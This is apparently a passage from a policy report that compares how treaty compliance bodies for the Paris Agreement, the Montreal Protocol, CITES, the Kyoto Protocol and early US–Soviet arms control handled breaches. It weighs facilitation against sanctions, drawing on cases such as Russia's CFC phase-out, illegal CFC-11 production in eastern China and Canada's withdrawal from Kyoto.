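### Did the committee make the difference?

The secretariat's legal director, Christine Adam, credited the committee's efforts with "driving the resolution" of 50 cases in 2025. Her total includes every case over a plan (41) or a report (9) that closed between April and early October, so she was crediting the committee for every party that filed. C2ES also concludes that the facilitative process increased compliance significantly. It may have, but nobody knows how many plans would have arrived anyway, because the committee opened cases against every party without a plan, which leaves no comparison group.

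The timing suggests that the political calendar mattered more. New plans had to arrive by the end of September to be included in the UN's summary for the annual climate summit in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025. Jennifer Bansard, a climate policy expert quoted in Hindustan Times' *Cause and effect*, thought this cut-off was much more relevant than the February deadline. Only 8 parties filed in the first three months after the committee opened its cases. Another 33 filed by early October, close to the cut-off.

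The largest batch, of 75, arrived between then and March. UNSDG's *NDC Insights Series*, from the UN's development agencies, counts 128 parties that filed in 2025, so at least 63 of the 75 filed in the last three months of the year, around the time of the summit. The batch also represents fewer than 75 separate decisions, because the EU and its 27 members file a single plan that counts as 28 parties, more than a third of the total.

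Filing then slowed. At most 22 parties submitted plans between New Year and the July meeting, although the committee was by then writing to governments individually. This is weak evidence against the committee, since the parties that still hadn't filed by 2026 were probably the hardest cases. But if its letters had been the main cause of the earlier improvement, filing should have slowed less abruptly.

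The missing reports allow a rough comparison. The least developed countries and small island states may file these reports when they choose, so the committee opened no cases against them. In April 2025, 61 of these 75 countries had not filed, and by July 2026, 14 of the 61 (23%) had done so. Over the same period, 23 of the 37 parties the committee was pursuing (62%) completed their reports. The difference is large and in the direction the committee's supporters would expect. However, the countries it left alone were generally poorer or smaller and had no binding deadline, and either fact could explain the whole gap.

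The committee itself also provided very little help. In autumn 2025 it consulted four parties, all online because it had no money to meet in person. Representatives of bodies that provide finance, technology and training joined where a party wanted them. By March one of the four had submitted its plan. The committee had an initial exchange with a fifth party in July 2026. It approved a guide to the resources available elsewhere, which it planned to include in its letters. The guide is a sensible thing to send to an overworked ministry, but it does not provide money for work such as an emissions inventory.

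Much more help came from other parts of the UN, whose teams supported 61 countries in preparing their plans, according to UNSDG. Some of the improvement fairly counts as evidence for the managerial view, because this help came without penalties and reached many of the countries that said they needed it. It also suggests that the funds and experts a facilitative committee can call on limit what it can achieve. The Paris committee has had to ask parties for voluntary contributions to support its own work.

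### What the plans promise

UN Climate Change had recorded new plans from 154 parties by the end of August 2026, according to the Emirati news agency WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports the UN's estimate that the plans, if carried out, would cut global emissions by 6% by 2035, or by 9% if poorer countries also meet the targets they have made conditional, usually on receiving support. It also reports that limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60% from 2019 levels, and staying below 2°C would take 37%.

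A year earlier, with new plans from only 64 parties, the UN had projected a cut of about 10%. The number of parties in compliance more than doubled while the projected result got worse. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one relied on assumptions for the missing plans and still included the United States. Even so, the committee's count of submitted plans would be a very misleading guide to climate progress.

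The objection that Downs and colleagues raise about shallow promises changes what the record can show about willingness. A reluctant government can avoid the committee's letters by filing a plan that promises only what it already expects to happen. Counting breaches will therefore mostly identify governments that were slow or overstretched. The unwilling ones will be among the parties that complied, and the committee has no power to ask about their targets.

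The parties could change that. They have asked the committee to review its rules and make recommendations for their meeting in November 2027. But the governments with the weakest targets would have to agree to any new power to question them.

The United States shows how little the committee's record can reveal. Under President Biden, it filed its plan in December 2024, well before the deadline, which almost every other large emitter missed. Donald Trump then returned to office and withdrew the country from the Agreement, effective January 2026. Any party may withdraw on a year's notice, so this was not a breach and the committee had no case to open, although the country produces about 11% of the world's emissions. The departure appears in the committee's statistics as a fall in the number of parties from 195 to 194.

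## Does help work without a threat behind it? The Montreal Protocol and the wildlife trade convention

The Paris committee has almost no money to offer and nothing it can withhold. The Montreal Protocol has a similar committee that looks for friendly solutions, but it also has a fund that pays developing countries to comply, a power to suspend a member's rights and a ban on trade with states that stay outside. Yang (2024), in *China’s enforcement of international environmental agreements*, reports that compliance was nearly complete, and often ahead of schedule, until scientists found signs of a large breach in 2018. Supporters of facilitation and supporters of sanctions both cite that record as evidence for their approach, so it matters which parts of the treaty produced it.

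### A committee with money and markets behind it

Parties can report their own breaches to the Implementation Committee, as Israel did in 2025. In 2024 it had consumed 4.33 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weighted by the harm they do to ozone, against a limit of 1.6. HCFCs replaced the more destructive chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in many products. The *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*, kept by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) Ozone Secretariat, shows that Israel was already working on a plan to return to compliance. Such plans usually set yearly limits, and a party that keeps to them can expect the others not to take action against it.

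The money comes from the Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in 1990 with $240 million. It pays for developing countries to switch to other chemicals, through projects run by the World Bank and three UN agencies. These countries' deadlines are also 10 to 15 years later than those of rich countries. China has received more from the Fund than any other country. The committee exchanges information with the Fund's managers, so it can connect a struggling government with a source of funding.

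The parties can also suspend a country's rights, including those concerning trade and funding, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*. For a country that relies on the Fund, losing that support is therefore a possible punishment.

The trade ban forbids parties to trade the controlled chemicals, or certain products that contain them, with states outside the treaty. It applies to outsiders whatever they do, so it is not a sanction for a breach. But it makes leaving expensive, and the parties can threaten to treat a member as an outsider. The treaty also lets them ban goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, although they decided in 1993 that this was not yet feasible.

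The parties to the Montreal Protocol do not punish every violation of its ban on trade with non-parties. In 2009 Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs to a country that had not joined the amendments covering them. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27* records a breach, but the parties took no further action because Russia had tightened its controls.

### Russia misses the deadline

An earlier Russian breach brought most of these tools into use. In 1990 Russian factories made about 110,000 of the Soviet Union's 125,000 tonnes of ozone-destroying chemicals. Russia had to stop making and using the main ones by 1 January 1996. It stayed within its limits through 1995, but Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, notes that this was because its economy had collapsed. The factories had not changed how they worked, so any economic recovery would put Russia in breach.

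Russia raised the problem in October 1994 and confirmed in May 1995 that it would miss the deadline. It asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its exports. It argued that the Soviet collapse was an event beyond its control that the parties had to take into account. It also complained that it was poorer than many of the countries it was supposed to help through the Fund, to which it owed over $54 million. Russia could not draw on the Fund itself because the treaty classed it as an industrialised country.

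The committee treated the May statement as a self-report, although Russia had not called it one. Technical experts told the members that without outside money the phase-out could run up to four years late. They added that doing nothing might be faster, since many companies that used the chemicals would go bankrupt, but that thousands of people would lose their jobs.

The committee and Russia could not agree on monitoring or trade. In December 1995 the full meeting of the parties adopted the committee's terms largely intact, despite Russia's objections and its demand for a vote. The secretariat said that one objector did not prevent a consensus. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, Russia could export the chemicals to industrialised parties within the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, but had to ensure that nobody there resold them to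 other parties. The parties did not extend the deadline, but they recommended international aid and said that payments should depend on Russia settling any problems with the committee.

The export limit stated where Russia could sell but only implied that it could not sell elsewhere. Several developing countries that competed with Russia for customers had wanted to shut it out of their markets explicitly, so protecting the ozone layer was not the only motive. Russia protested that the parties had skipped the milder steps on their list and gone straight to the harshest. The objection had some merit, because the deadline was still a few weeks away and Russia had not yet missed it. The mixed view recommends help first and penalties later, but the parties offered Russia aid and restricted its exports on the same day. Russia was nevertheless introducing new export controls by February 1996.

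The aid came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, which paid in three instalments. Before releasing the second, the GEF wanted confirmation that Russia had answered the committee's questions satisfactorily. This gave the committee, which had no budget for Russia, some control over the GEF's aid.

At the end of 1996 the parties formally found Russia in breach and kept the aid conditional. They had reason to be patient, because Russian consumption of CFCs had fallen from 20,990 weighted tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. Two years later, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, they noted Russia's promise to end production and consumption by 1 June 2000. They would treat Russia like a party in good standing as long as it kept to its plan, but they cautioned that if it failed, they would consider suspending its rights and acting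 to cut off the trade in CFCs.

Russia failed to cut its production of the chemicals, which doubled from 14,196 weighted tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). The World Bank, which managed the aid, had already recognized that companies using CFCs would not hurry to replace them while they were cheap, and that the factories would keep selling CFCs unless somebody paid them to stop.

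In October 2000 the World Bank and Russia signed a $26.2 million grant, funded by ten governments and the GEF, to close Russia's plants making ozone-depleting substances, according to edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*. Russia stopped production on 20 December. Seven companies then shared $17.3 million in compensation, but only after inspectors had confirmed that the plants were shut, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. The World Bank was to monitor the sites for another five years. The plants could have made 140,000 tonnes a year, roughly half the world's capacity. The grant came to about $900 for each tonne they made in 2000.

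The GEF spent about $52 million in Russia, including its share of the closure grant, and the companies it supported contributed $24.3 million of their own. The Russian government contributed no money. At their next meeting, the parties noted that Russia had missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. In the same decision they expressed their appreciation that production had ended, and they never carried out the threat of 1998.

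Part of this result supports the managerial view. Russia wanted to remain a member, and new equipment let companies stop using CFCs without closing. But the factories that made CFCs needed a reason to give up the income rather than training, and the compensation was closer to a buyout than to help. The timing also suggests that the payment mattered more than the caution, since output rose after the caution and stopped when the money was ready. Werksman had judged in 1996 that the aid would probably outweigh the loosely worded trade limits. The limits may still have persuaded the government to negotiate, as may its fear of losing the aid. A committee that could only give advice would be unable to limit trade or withhold aid.

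### The gas that nobody reported

In the Russian case, the committee knew about the breach because Russia had announced it. But governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, which the treaty had banned worldwide from 2010. In May 2018, scientists from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and European universities published measurements showing that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling much more slowly than before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2013, probably because of new production in East Asia.

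The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then bought foam chemicals in China through online sellers and had them tested. It accused 18 companies of using or selling CFC-11. The likely motive was price. In 2012, China had tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings, which increased demand for good insulation. At the same time, it was beginning to phase out the HCFC that foam makers were using. That HCFC became expensive, and some companies secretly went back to CFC-11.

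China first responded at a meeting of the parties in July 2018, where it denounced the group's report as "baseless accusations". Samoa warned that the efforts of small island states would be wasted if large producers did not comply. Japan came closest to making a threat, observing that it might be hard to keep supporting the Multilateral Fund at the same level if recipients were still producing the gas.

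Between August and October, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in the products of ten and discovered two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. In November China admitted to the other parties that its monitoring was extremely weak. It ran a second national campaign in the summer of 2019, with portable detectors. By then a further study had traced a large share of the new emissions to eastern China. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, an article by the study's researchers in Dialogue Earth, said the results strongly suggested a violation of the Protocol.

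NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) gives average emissions before, during and after the episode.

| Period | World (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2017 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

Each world figure could be wrong by about 10,000 tonnes, but the changes are more certain than the totals. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, attribute at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. They think tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere probably explains the fall, which came too early for the pandemic to have caused it. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, are slightly more cautious, saying that "perhaps" the reporting and the response by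 Chinese industry and government prevented a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

Some caution is sensible, because 29.9 tonnes is tiny compared with an increase of nearly 8,000 tonnes a year in eastern China alone. Either the inspectors missed most of the producers, who then stopped out of fear, or the producers had already begun to stop. Park and colleagues date the decline in production to 2017–2018, so some of it may have come before the publicity. No one knows who was responsible for the rest of the increase, since large parts of the world have no monitoring station close enough to trace it. The gas trapped in new foam will keep leaking for years.

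The committee had little to do with the discovery, because governments' own figures indicated that the ban was working. Independent stations found the problem, and campaigners helped to identify the companies. The parties asked their scientific and technical panels for more information, and the Fund's managers received progress reports from China. EIA (2019) reported that governments at the parties' 2019 meeting in Rome disagreed over whether to focus on improving the treaty's institutions or on who was accountable for the illegal production. The decision they adopted, published in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, does not name China and asks any party that learns it has exceeded its CFC-11 limit to report itself and explain why.

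The treaty response still succeeded without sanctions between states. China faced public embarrassment and a hint about funding, and it acted within months. The Chinese government does not seem to have wanted the emissions, which helped. Small companies were cheating to save money, and the state lacked the means to catch them. The companies did face punishment within China, through inspections and prosecutions. A government that had ordered the production itself would have been much harder to shame and would have had no reason to send inspectors.

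### Suspending the wildlife trade

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) relies more openly on sanctions than the Montreal Protocol does. Countries in the 1973 treaty use permits to control trade in more than 40,000 species. Its Standing Committee, made up of member governments, can recommend that all parties suspend commercial trade in those species with a country that breaks the rules. The committee usually starts with questions, warnings and deadlines, and countries without adequate wildlife laws can get help drafting them. The suspension is formally only a recommendation, but importing countries generally follow it.

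The committee has recommended suspensions against dozens of countries since 1985, for reasons that range from missing annual reports to widespread smuggling. A single success rate would hide large differences between these cases, because a government can file a late report quickly but may need years to bring smuggling under control.

Some governments responded quickly. The committee recommended a trade suspension against Thailand in 1991, and Thailand passed a new wildlife law within about a year. Italy, one of the few rich countries to face a suspension, improved its controls after one in 1992. Both had valuable exports to lose. The United Arab Emirates instead left the treaty in 1988, while under a suspension, and rejoined in 1990. Somalia stayed suspended for well over a decade because it had no working government to write and enforce a wildlife law. Trade penalties seem to work best on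 governments that are able to comply and have something to sell, as the managerial view would also predict.

A trade penalty quickly got Mexico to improve a conservation plan, but enforcing the plan at sea was a separate problem. Fishermen in the Gulf of California illegally net the totoaba, a fish whose swim bladder sells for high prices in China. The nets also drown the vaquita, a small porpoise with perhaps ten left alive. In March 2023, after years of requests, CITES recommended suspending trade with Mexico because its plan to stop the fishing was inadequate. This threatened exports unrelated to totoaba, such as crocodile leather. Mexico produced an acceptable plan in less than three weeks, and the suspension ended.

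CITES is therefore good evidence that the threat of lost trade gets a government's attention, but weaker evidence that trade suspensions protect animals. It also does not show that help is unnecessary, since many of the countries on the list are poor and need trained officials as well as a reason to act.

### Reminders alone

One duty under the Montreal Protocol comes close to testing facilitation by itself. Every two years, parties must report what they have done on research, alternatives to the controlled chemicals and public awareness. The committee has repeatedly told them that this is a legal obligation. Yet EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) notes that in ten years only three parties submitted any of these reports, five reports in total, and that none has arrived since 2020.

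The same governments are much better at reporting how much of the chemicals they produce and trade. About 82% met the September deadline in 2023, the worst year in a decade. This may be because production and trade data can lead to a committee case, which can affect a country's funding or trade, whereas hardly anything happens to a government that ignores the other report. Governments may also think that nobody reads that report. Reminders about it achieved even less than those under the Paris Agreement, which at least produced many replies.

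Newer environmental treaties have mostly copied the facilitative part of the Montreal Protocol's design. *New generation of environmental noncompliance procedures and the question of legitimacy* argues that these treaties' procedures owe their legitimacy to facilitation and to ruling out any far-reaching suspension of a party's rights. Those features make the procedures easier to accept, but the ozone committee also had money and trade measures to draw on when Russia stopped cooperating. A committee with similar rules but neither of those tools should not expect the same results.

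Compliance also depended heavily on cheap substitutes. Both large breaches happened where the banned chemical cost less than its replacement. Russia could not yet make its own substitutes, and importing them was expensive. Chinese foam makers returned to CFC-11 when the price of the alternative rose. Where companies could switch cheaply, a government had little to gain by cheating, so the committee mostly dealt with late data and small overruns.

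Help can create that situation as well as benefit from it. One Russian aerosol maker used its GEF grant to replace CFCs, then attracted foreign investors and began exporting to Western Europe. The World Bank considered such conversions practically irreversible because the companies no longer had a use for the old chemicals. These conversions are the strongest evidence for facilitation in the ozone record, but they depend on a safer product that companies can accept and on somebody paying for the change.

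## Do penalties drive states away? The Kyoto Protocol

Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading the controlled chemicals with outsiders, so a country that left would lose that trade. The Kyoto Protocol had heavier formal penalties for its members, but a country that left or never joined lost very little.

Under Kyoto, industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012. Each country had an allowance in tonnes for the whole period. It could sell any surplus, or, if it emitted more than its allowance, buy allowances from others or pay for cuts in developing countries, which had no limits.

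### Two branches and a deduction

The compliance committee had two branches of ten members each. The facilitative branch gave advice and was meant to be an "early warning system" for countries likely to miss their targets, in the words of Climate Action Network (2021), an alliance of campaign groups. The enforcement branch could impose penalties. When the committee started work in 2006, the head of the UN Environment Programme said the Protocol now had "teeth" (IEMA, *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases*, 2006).

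The UNFCCC's official guide, *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*, describes the penalties. Expert teams reviewed each country's emissions accounts and could refer problems to the committee. A country whose accounts broke the rules had to submit a plan for correcting them, and it could lose the right to trade allowances. Suspending trading made sense because a country that cannot count its emissions might sell allowances it needs itself.

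A country that emitted more than its allowance had 100 days after the final review to buy enough to cover the difference. If it was still short, the enforcement branch would publicly declare it in breach, demand a plan and stop it from selling allowances. The branch would also take 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every tonne of excess.

Suppose a country exceeds its emissions allowance by 100 million tonnes. It loses 130 million tonnes from its allowance for the next period. At €10 a tonne, it avoids spending €1 billion now but must spend €1.3 billion later. If it buys the allowances five years later at the same price, the extra 30% equals about 5.4% interest a year. The penalty is closer to a loan than a fine, and a government that expected allowances to get cheaper might have been happy to take it.

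The country might also never repay. The deduction could come only out of a later allowance, and countries negotiated those allowances themselves. A country that owed 130 million tonnes could ask for a limit 130 million tonnes higher, and the others might agree in order to keep it in the treaty. The country could also refuse another target, which would leave nothing to deduct from, or withdraw with a year's notice. The penalty's legal force was doubtful too, because Article 18 of the Protocol required an amendment for any binding consequences and the parties adopted the procedure by an ordinary decision.

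The weakness became obvious in February 2025, when the enforcement branch confirmed that Liechtenstein had broken its emissions commitment for the second period, 2013–2020, as UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025) records. Africa Eco News' *COP30* (2025) notes that there is no third period, so there was no later allowance to reduce. The committee still closed the case that year.

### Seven countries with faulty accounts

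Between 2008 and 2012 the enforcement branch found seven countries in breach, in each case because of how the country calculated its emissions or allowances. The Climate Litigation Database gives the date for Greece, and UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2011) and its successor give the dates for most of the others.

| Country | Problem | Found in breach | Resolved | Time without trading rights |
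|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Inventory system | April 2008 | November 2008 | 7 months |
| Croatia | Size of its allowance | November 2009 | February 2012 | 26 months |
| Bulgaria | Inventory system | June 2010 | February 2011 | 7 months |
| Romania | Inventory system | August 2011 | July 2012 | 10.5 months |
| Ukraine | Inventory system | October 2011 | March 2012 | 5 months |
| Lithuania | Inventory system | December 2011 | October 2012 | 10 months |
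| Slovakia | Inventory system | August 2012 | July 2013 | None |

An inventory system is the staff, offices and methods a country uses to estimate its emissions. In Greece, reviewers doubted that the staff had the necessary technical skills or could do the work on time. On the managerial view, this is a lack of capacity, and the remedy is help. Yet five countries that lost their trading rights over such problems corrected them in about eight months on average. Among them, Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine had a strong reason to hurry, because their industry had collapsed after 1990 and left them with large surpluses of emission allowances to sell. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012) records, to the second, when Ukraine could trade again.

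Slovakia offers a rough comparison because the branch considered its problems too limited to justify a suspension. Slovakia took ten and a half months to resolve them, which is longer than the average for the suspended countries but the same as Romania. Part of that time was spent waiting for the next annual review, so Slovakia may have fixed the problems earlier. Comparing one country that wasn't suspended with five that were suggests, at most, that suspension might have saved a few months.

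Croatia fought back, claiming a larger allowance under an earlier decision by the climate convention's members, which the branch ruled did not apply to Kyoto. It appealed in January 2010, saying it could not meet its commitments without the larger allowance, and refused to write a plan while the appeal was pending. The parties discussed the matter without reaching a decision. Croatia withdrew the appeal in August 2011 and later accepted the reviewers' figure. By 2014 the facilitative branch considered it on track to meet the target it had called impossible. The lost trading rights may have changed Croatia's mind, but it was also about to join the European Union and had good reason to settle a dispute over environmental rules.

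### The branch that wrote letters

The facilitative branch did much less. In its first eleven years, no country brought its own difficulties to the committee, and the enforcement branch referred no cases to the facilitative branch, according to UNFCCC's *Experience of the facilitative branch of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee* (2017).

The facilitative branch received one complaint. In May 2006 South Africa, on behalf of a large group of developing countries, accused 15 countries of submitting reports late. Two had filed by the time the branch considered the matter. For the other 13, members could not reach the three-quarters majority needed either to proceed or to drop the case, so the branch took no action. The committee twice asked the parties what it should do about late reports and received no guidance. The branch did write to Monaco, which promised its overdue report by early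 November 2010 and delivered it in March 2011.

Part of the explanation is how the rules assigned cases to the two branches. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, each case would have started with help and moved to penalties if that failed. Under Kyoto, the branch depended on which rule a country had broken. Some countries facing enforcement asked to move to the facilitative branch, but the enforcement branch refused as long as a mandatory requirement remained unmet. The facilitative branch therefore had few serious cases, so its record is a poor guide to what facilitation could have achieved with them.

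Canada was the exception, and it should have been an ideal case for early warning. Its target was 6% below its 1990 emissions, but its projected emissions for 2008–2012 were 21% above the 1990 level. The branch noted a potential problem in October 2011 and agreed to keep looking into it. In December, Canada announced that it was leaving. The branch did not write to offer advice until 9 February 2012. Canada replied in April that it would no longer be a party when the committee assessed compliance, so it saw little value in talking.

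### Why Canada left

Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first period ended. Canada was projected to exceed its allowance each year by 27% of its 1990 emissions, which were about 594 million tonnes. Over five years, the excess would have been roughly 800 million tonnes. The penalty would have been a deduction of 1,040 million tonnes, or about 1.7 years of emissions at the level Canada was promising for 2020.

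These penalties gave Canada little reason to leave. It had already said that it would not accept a target for the second period, so there would have been nothing to deduct from. A ban on selling allowances would hardly have mattered either, since Canada had none to spare. If it had stayed, it would mainly have faced a public finding of breach and a demand for a plan. Still, the timing suggests that it wanted to avoid the finding. The government could have given notice from early 2008, but it waited until almost the last date that would get it out before the first period ended.

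The environment minister, Peter Kent, gave cost as the main reason. He said that meeting the target would mean sending C$14 billion abroad, or about C$17.50 for each of the 800 million tonnes. This estimate proved far too high. The price of the main UN carbon credits was already falling and dropped below €1 a tonne in late 2012, and countries had until November 2015 to buy, according to UNFCCC (2015). Purchases on Canada's scale would have raised the price, but probably to nothing like C$17.50. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2011. However, a lower price might not have changed Canada's decision, because it had told reviewers before announcing its withdrawal that it did not plan to make much use of the trading system.

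Politics explains some of that reluctance. The Liberal government that ratified Kyoto in 2002 lost power in 2006 to Stephen Harper's Conservatives, and Harper had once called the treaty a "socialist scheme". But emissions were already about a quarter above the 1990 level when the Liberals left office, so the change of government explains Canada's withdrawal better than it explains why the country was going to miss its target.

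The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canadian companies competed with American ones that had no limits under it. Canada's letter to the facilitative branch shows how closely it was following the United States. In it, Canada cited new vehicle rules that created a common North American standard, and a 2020 emissions target of 17% below 2005 levels, the same as the American target.

Like Canada, Japan was above its target and had refused a second one, so the deduction could not hurt it. But Japan bought credits and complied. Since both countries faced the same penalty, it cannot explain why only Canada left. Canada's gap was several times larger relative to its emissions, its main trading partner was outside the treaty, and its government already disliked the treaty. The compliance system probably affected when Canada left more than whether it left.

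### The problem of countries outside

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty has to deter countries from staying out as well as from cheating. A simplified version of his model, with 100 identical countries, shows why. Cutting emissions costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Treaty members cut only if the cuts leave them better off as a group.

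| Other members | Payoff from joining and cutting | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0, because three members alone would not cut |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 99 | 96.5 | 99 |

A fourth country will join because the treaty fails without it, but a fifth does better by staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts. The treaty ends up with four members, although all 100 countries would be far better off if everyone joined.

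Now suppose that all 100 have joined and that the treaty fines a member 10 for failing to cut. A member that cheats then gets 89, less than the 96.5 from complying, but a country that leaves avoids the fine and gets 99. If outsiders also lose 3, perhaps because members restrict trade with them, a country that leaves gets 96, so everyone stays. In this model, any loss to outsiders above 2.5 is enough to keep every country in the treaty.

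Barrett considers participation the harder problem. A treaty that can make staying out unattractive can usually deter cheating too, since its members can treat a cheating state like an outsider. The Montreal Protocol could do this with trade restrictions, but Kyoto could not, because such restrictions are much harder to design for climate change, where making almost anything causes emissions. Trade restrictions are also credible only if members are willing to bear their own share of the lost trade. The drafts for AI agreements also aim to deter states from staying out or leaving. Trager would have members refuse chips to uncertified countries, and the MIRI draft would leave a departing state open to attack.

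The United States, Kyoto's largest absentee, rejected the protocol because of its own emissions target and the lack of targets for competitors such as China, before there was a penalty to fear. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in March 2001, eight months before negotiators settled the details of the compliance system.

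The American absence also weakened the treaty for those who remained. Kyoto could take effect only once industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, put the ratifying countries' share at 43.9% in June 2003, so the treaty's entry into force depended on Russia. Russia already had an allowance far above its emissions. In 2001 negotiators had also given Russia, Japan and Canada generous credits for their forests, partly to keep their support. A country that can credibly threaten to stay out can demand an easier target, and penalties for breach do not make that target harder.

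### What the Paris negotiators changed

Kyoto gave the negotiators of the Paris Agreement good reasons to avoid penalties. Canada had left the treaty, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand had stayed but refused targets for the second period. The countries that accepted targets produced only around 15% of global emissions. Those targets did not become legally binding until 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

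But Kyoto's record was only one consideration. Its enforcement branch had judged only industrialised countries, whereas under Paris every country would have duties. Many developing countries wanted stricter treatment for rich countries than for themselves, and Bolivia proposed an international climate tribunal. The Obama administration opposed legally binding emissions targets because it wanted an agreement it could join without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Once governments had agreed to choose their own targets and have no legal duty to meet them, an enforcement branch would have had little to punish. Both rich and poor countries could accept a single committee without penalties.

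The negotiators adapted Kyoto's facilitative branch for the Paris committee. The later rules require the committee to open a case over a missing plan or report, which avoids the kind of deadlock that left 13 countries' late reports unexamined in 2006.

Dropping the penalties probably helped bring countries into the Paris Agreement, but it did not keep them all in. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. A government that objects to a treaty's purpose can leave whether or not the treaty has penalties, as Canada's did with Kyoto.

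### A small treaty or a weak one

Canada's withdrawal cannot show that penalties drive states away, because it was only one of 37 countries with first-period targets in force and several explanations fit its decision. It does show that a penalty confined to members will not keep a government in a treaty it is willing to leave. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed the same thing in a case where breaking the obligation was far more dangerous.

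The other 36 countries stayed. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that all 36 complied, though nine emitted more than their targets allowed and covered the difference through the trading system. Supporters of enforcement can fairly point out that some of these governments spent substantial sums to keep their promises. But compliance was complete partly because the country with the largest gap between its emissions and its target had left, and partly because the former communist countries had targets that required little of them. Assessments of a treaty based on its members' compliance should therefore also count the countries that left.

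Emissions figures do not settle the argument either. AirClim's *Kyoto Protocol was not failure* (2024), a briefing by a campaign group, calculates that by 2020 the countries with second-period targets had cut emissions by 28% from 1990 levels, while industrialised countries without such targets had cut theirs by 15%. The countries that accepted targets were mostly those that already wanted strong climate policies, so the treaty may explain little of the difference. Meanwhile, emissions in developing countries rose by 150%, and the global total rose by half.

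Supporters of a softer approach could say that this happens when a treaty covers too few countries, but a treaty can also keep its members by requiring very little. If members produce 15% of the world's emissions and cut them by 20%, the global total falls by 3%. A treaty that covers 90% of emissions achieves the same result with a cut of about 3.3%. The second treaty has far more members and may have a better compliance record, but it reduces global emissions by no more than the first. Its advantage is that its members might later agree to do more, as countries did to protect the ozone layer.

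## What happens when a breach is deliberate and concerns security? The arms-control record

Most breaches of the environmental treaties came from weak ministries, late paperwork or companies that wanted a cheaper chemical. Arms-control treaties also have to deal with governments that deliberately break a promise and hide it, hoping to gain a military advantage. Chayes and Chayes conceded that parties reasonably demand stricter compliance where security is at stake. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union oversaw their first nuclear agreements through a commission that could not punish either side.

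### A private commission for two rivals

The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to oversee the ABM Treaty, the interim SALT agreement on offensive missiles and a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The commissioners took turns presiding, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. The commission had no outside chairman and no power to rule that a party was in breach, so a question stayed open until both sides were satisfied or one of them dropped it.

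It also had no inspectors. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), when American intelligence noticed something odd, officials from several agencies studied it and the president decided whether to raise it with Moscow. The treaties protected this monitoring by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide weapons from them.

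By July 1979 the United States had raised eight questions and the Soviet Union six. The State Department's account of them, printed with the hearing, includes these:

| Raised by | Question | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Did new Soviet silos contain forbidden missiles? | Moscow said they were launch-control bunkers, and American intelligence came to agree |
| United States | Was an air-defence radar tracking ballistic missiles during tests? | Moscow denied any breach, but the activity soon stopped |
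| United States | Why had the Soviet Union not dismantled old missile launchers on time? | Moscow admitted that 41 were late and finished them by an agreed date |
| United States | Why was there a large net over a test silo? | Moscow said the rule did not apply, then removed the net |
| Soviet Union | Were large shelters over American silos hiding something? | The United States shrank them by almost half, then stopped using them |
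| Soviet Union | Had the United States properly dismantled a missile-defence site in Montana? | American officials showed photographs from before and after |

Several of these answers let a government change what it was doing without admitting fault, which is much easier in private. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the senators that confidentiality had made the exchanges fairly candid, though he acknowledged that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. The Soviet side complained when American newspapers reported alleged violations before a special session in 1975.

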